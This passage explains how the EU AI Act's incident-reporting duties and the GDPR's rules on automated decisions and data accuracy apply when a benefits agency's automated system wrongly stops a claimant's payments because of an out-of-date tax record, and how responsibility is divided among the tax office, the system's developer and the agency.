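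If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must tell the provider immediately. The provider then normally has up to 15 days to report it, but only ten after a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Wrongly stopping a benefit would probably count as a serious incident only if it breached EU law that protects fundamental rights, so many ordinary data faults may never lead to a report.

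When the reporting duty in Article 73 begins is uncertain. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which the duty depends, but did not postpone Article 73 by name. A Commission notice about draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025), had given August 2026 as the start date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendments.

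Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A token signature does not avoid this rule. In their guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A benefits agency whose officials confirm almost every flag could face the same argument.

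The GDPR's accuracy principle is more useful for dealing with an out-of-date record than its rules on human involvement. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct errors without delay. An organisation that corrects a record must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

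### Who is responsible

In the bakery worker's case, three organisations share the responsibility. The tax office is best placed to keep records current and pass on their dates. The developer can examine the training labels and warn the agency about known weaknesses. The agency has to check live data, give its officials access to independent evidence and answer for the decision.

The AI Act supports this division only in part. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies AI models, tools, services, components or processes for the system. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. The Act does not list data among these supplies. Even if a data feed counts as a service, the duty concerns what suppliers owe the provider,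 and the tax office sends its live records to the deployer.

It is unclear who is responsible for some of the work described here. None of these articles of the AI Act expressly requires anyone to measure a catch rate or reopen decisions that used faulty data. A provider's corrective action may fix the software without repaying claimants. The GDPR's duty to pass on corrections covers organisations that received the record, but it is less clear whether the duty extends to a training label that one of them derived from the record.

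The tax office and the benefits agency could settle much of this in a written agreement that specifies how often the tax office confirms employment records, how quickly each side reports a fault, and who pays for reopening cases. Without one, the benefits agency should reopen cases at its own expense and settle who pays afterwards, because only it can restart the payments.
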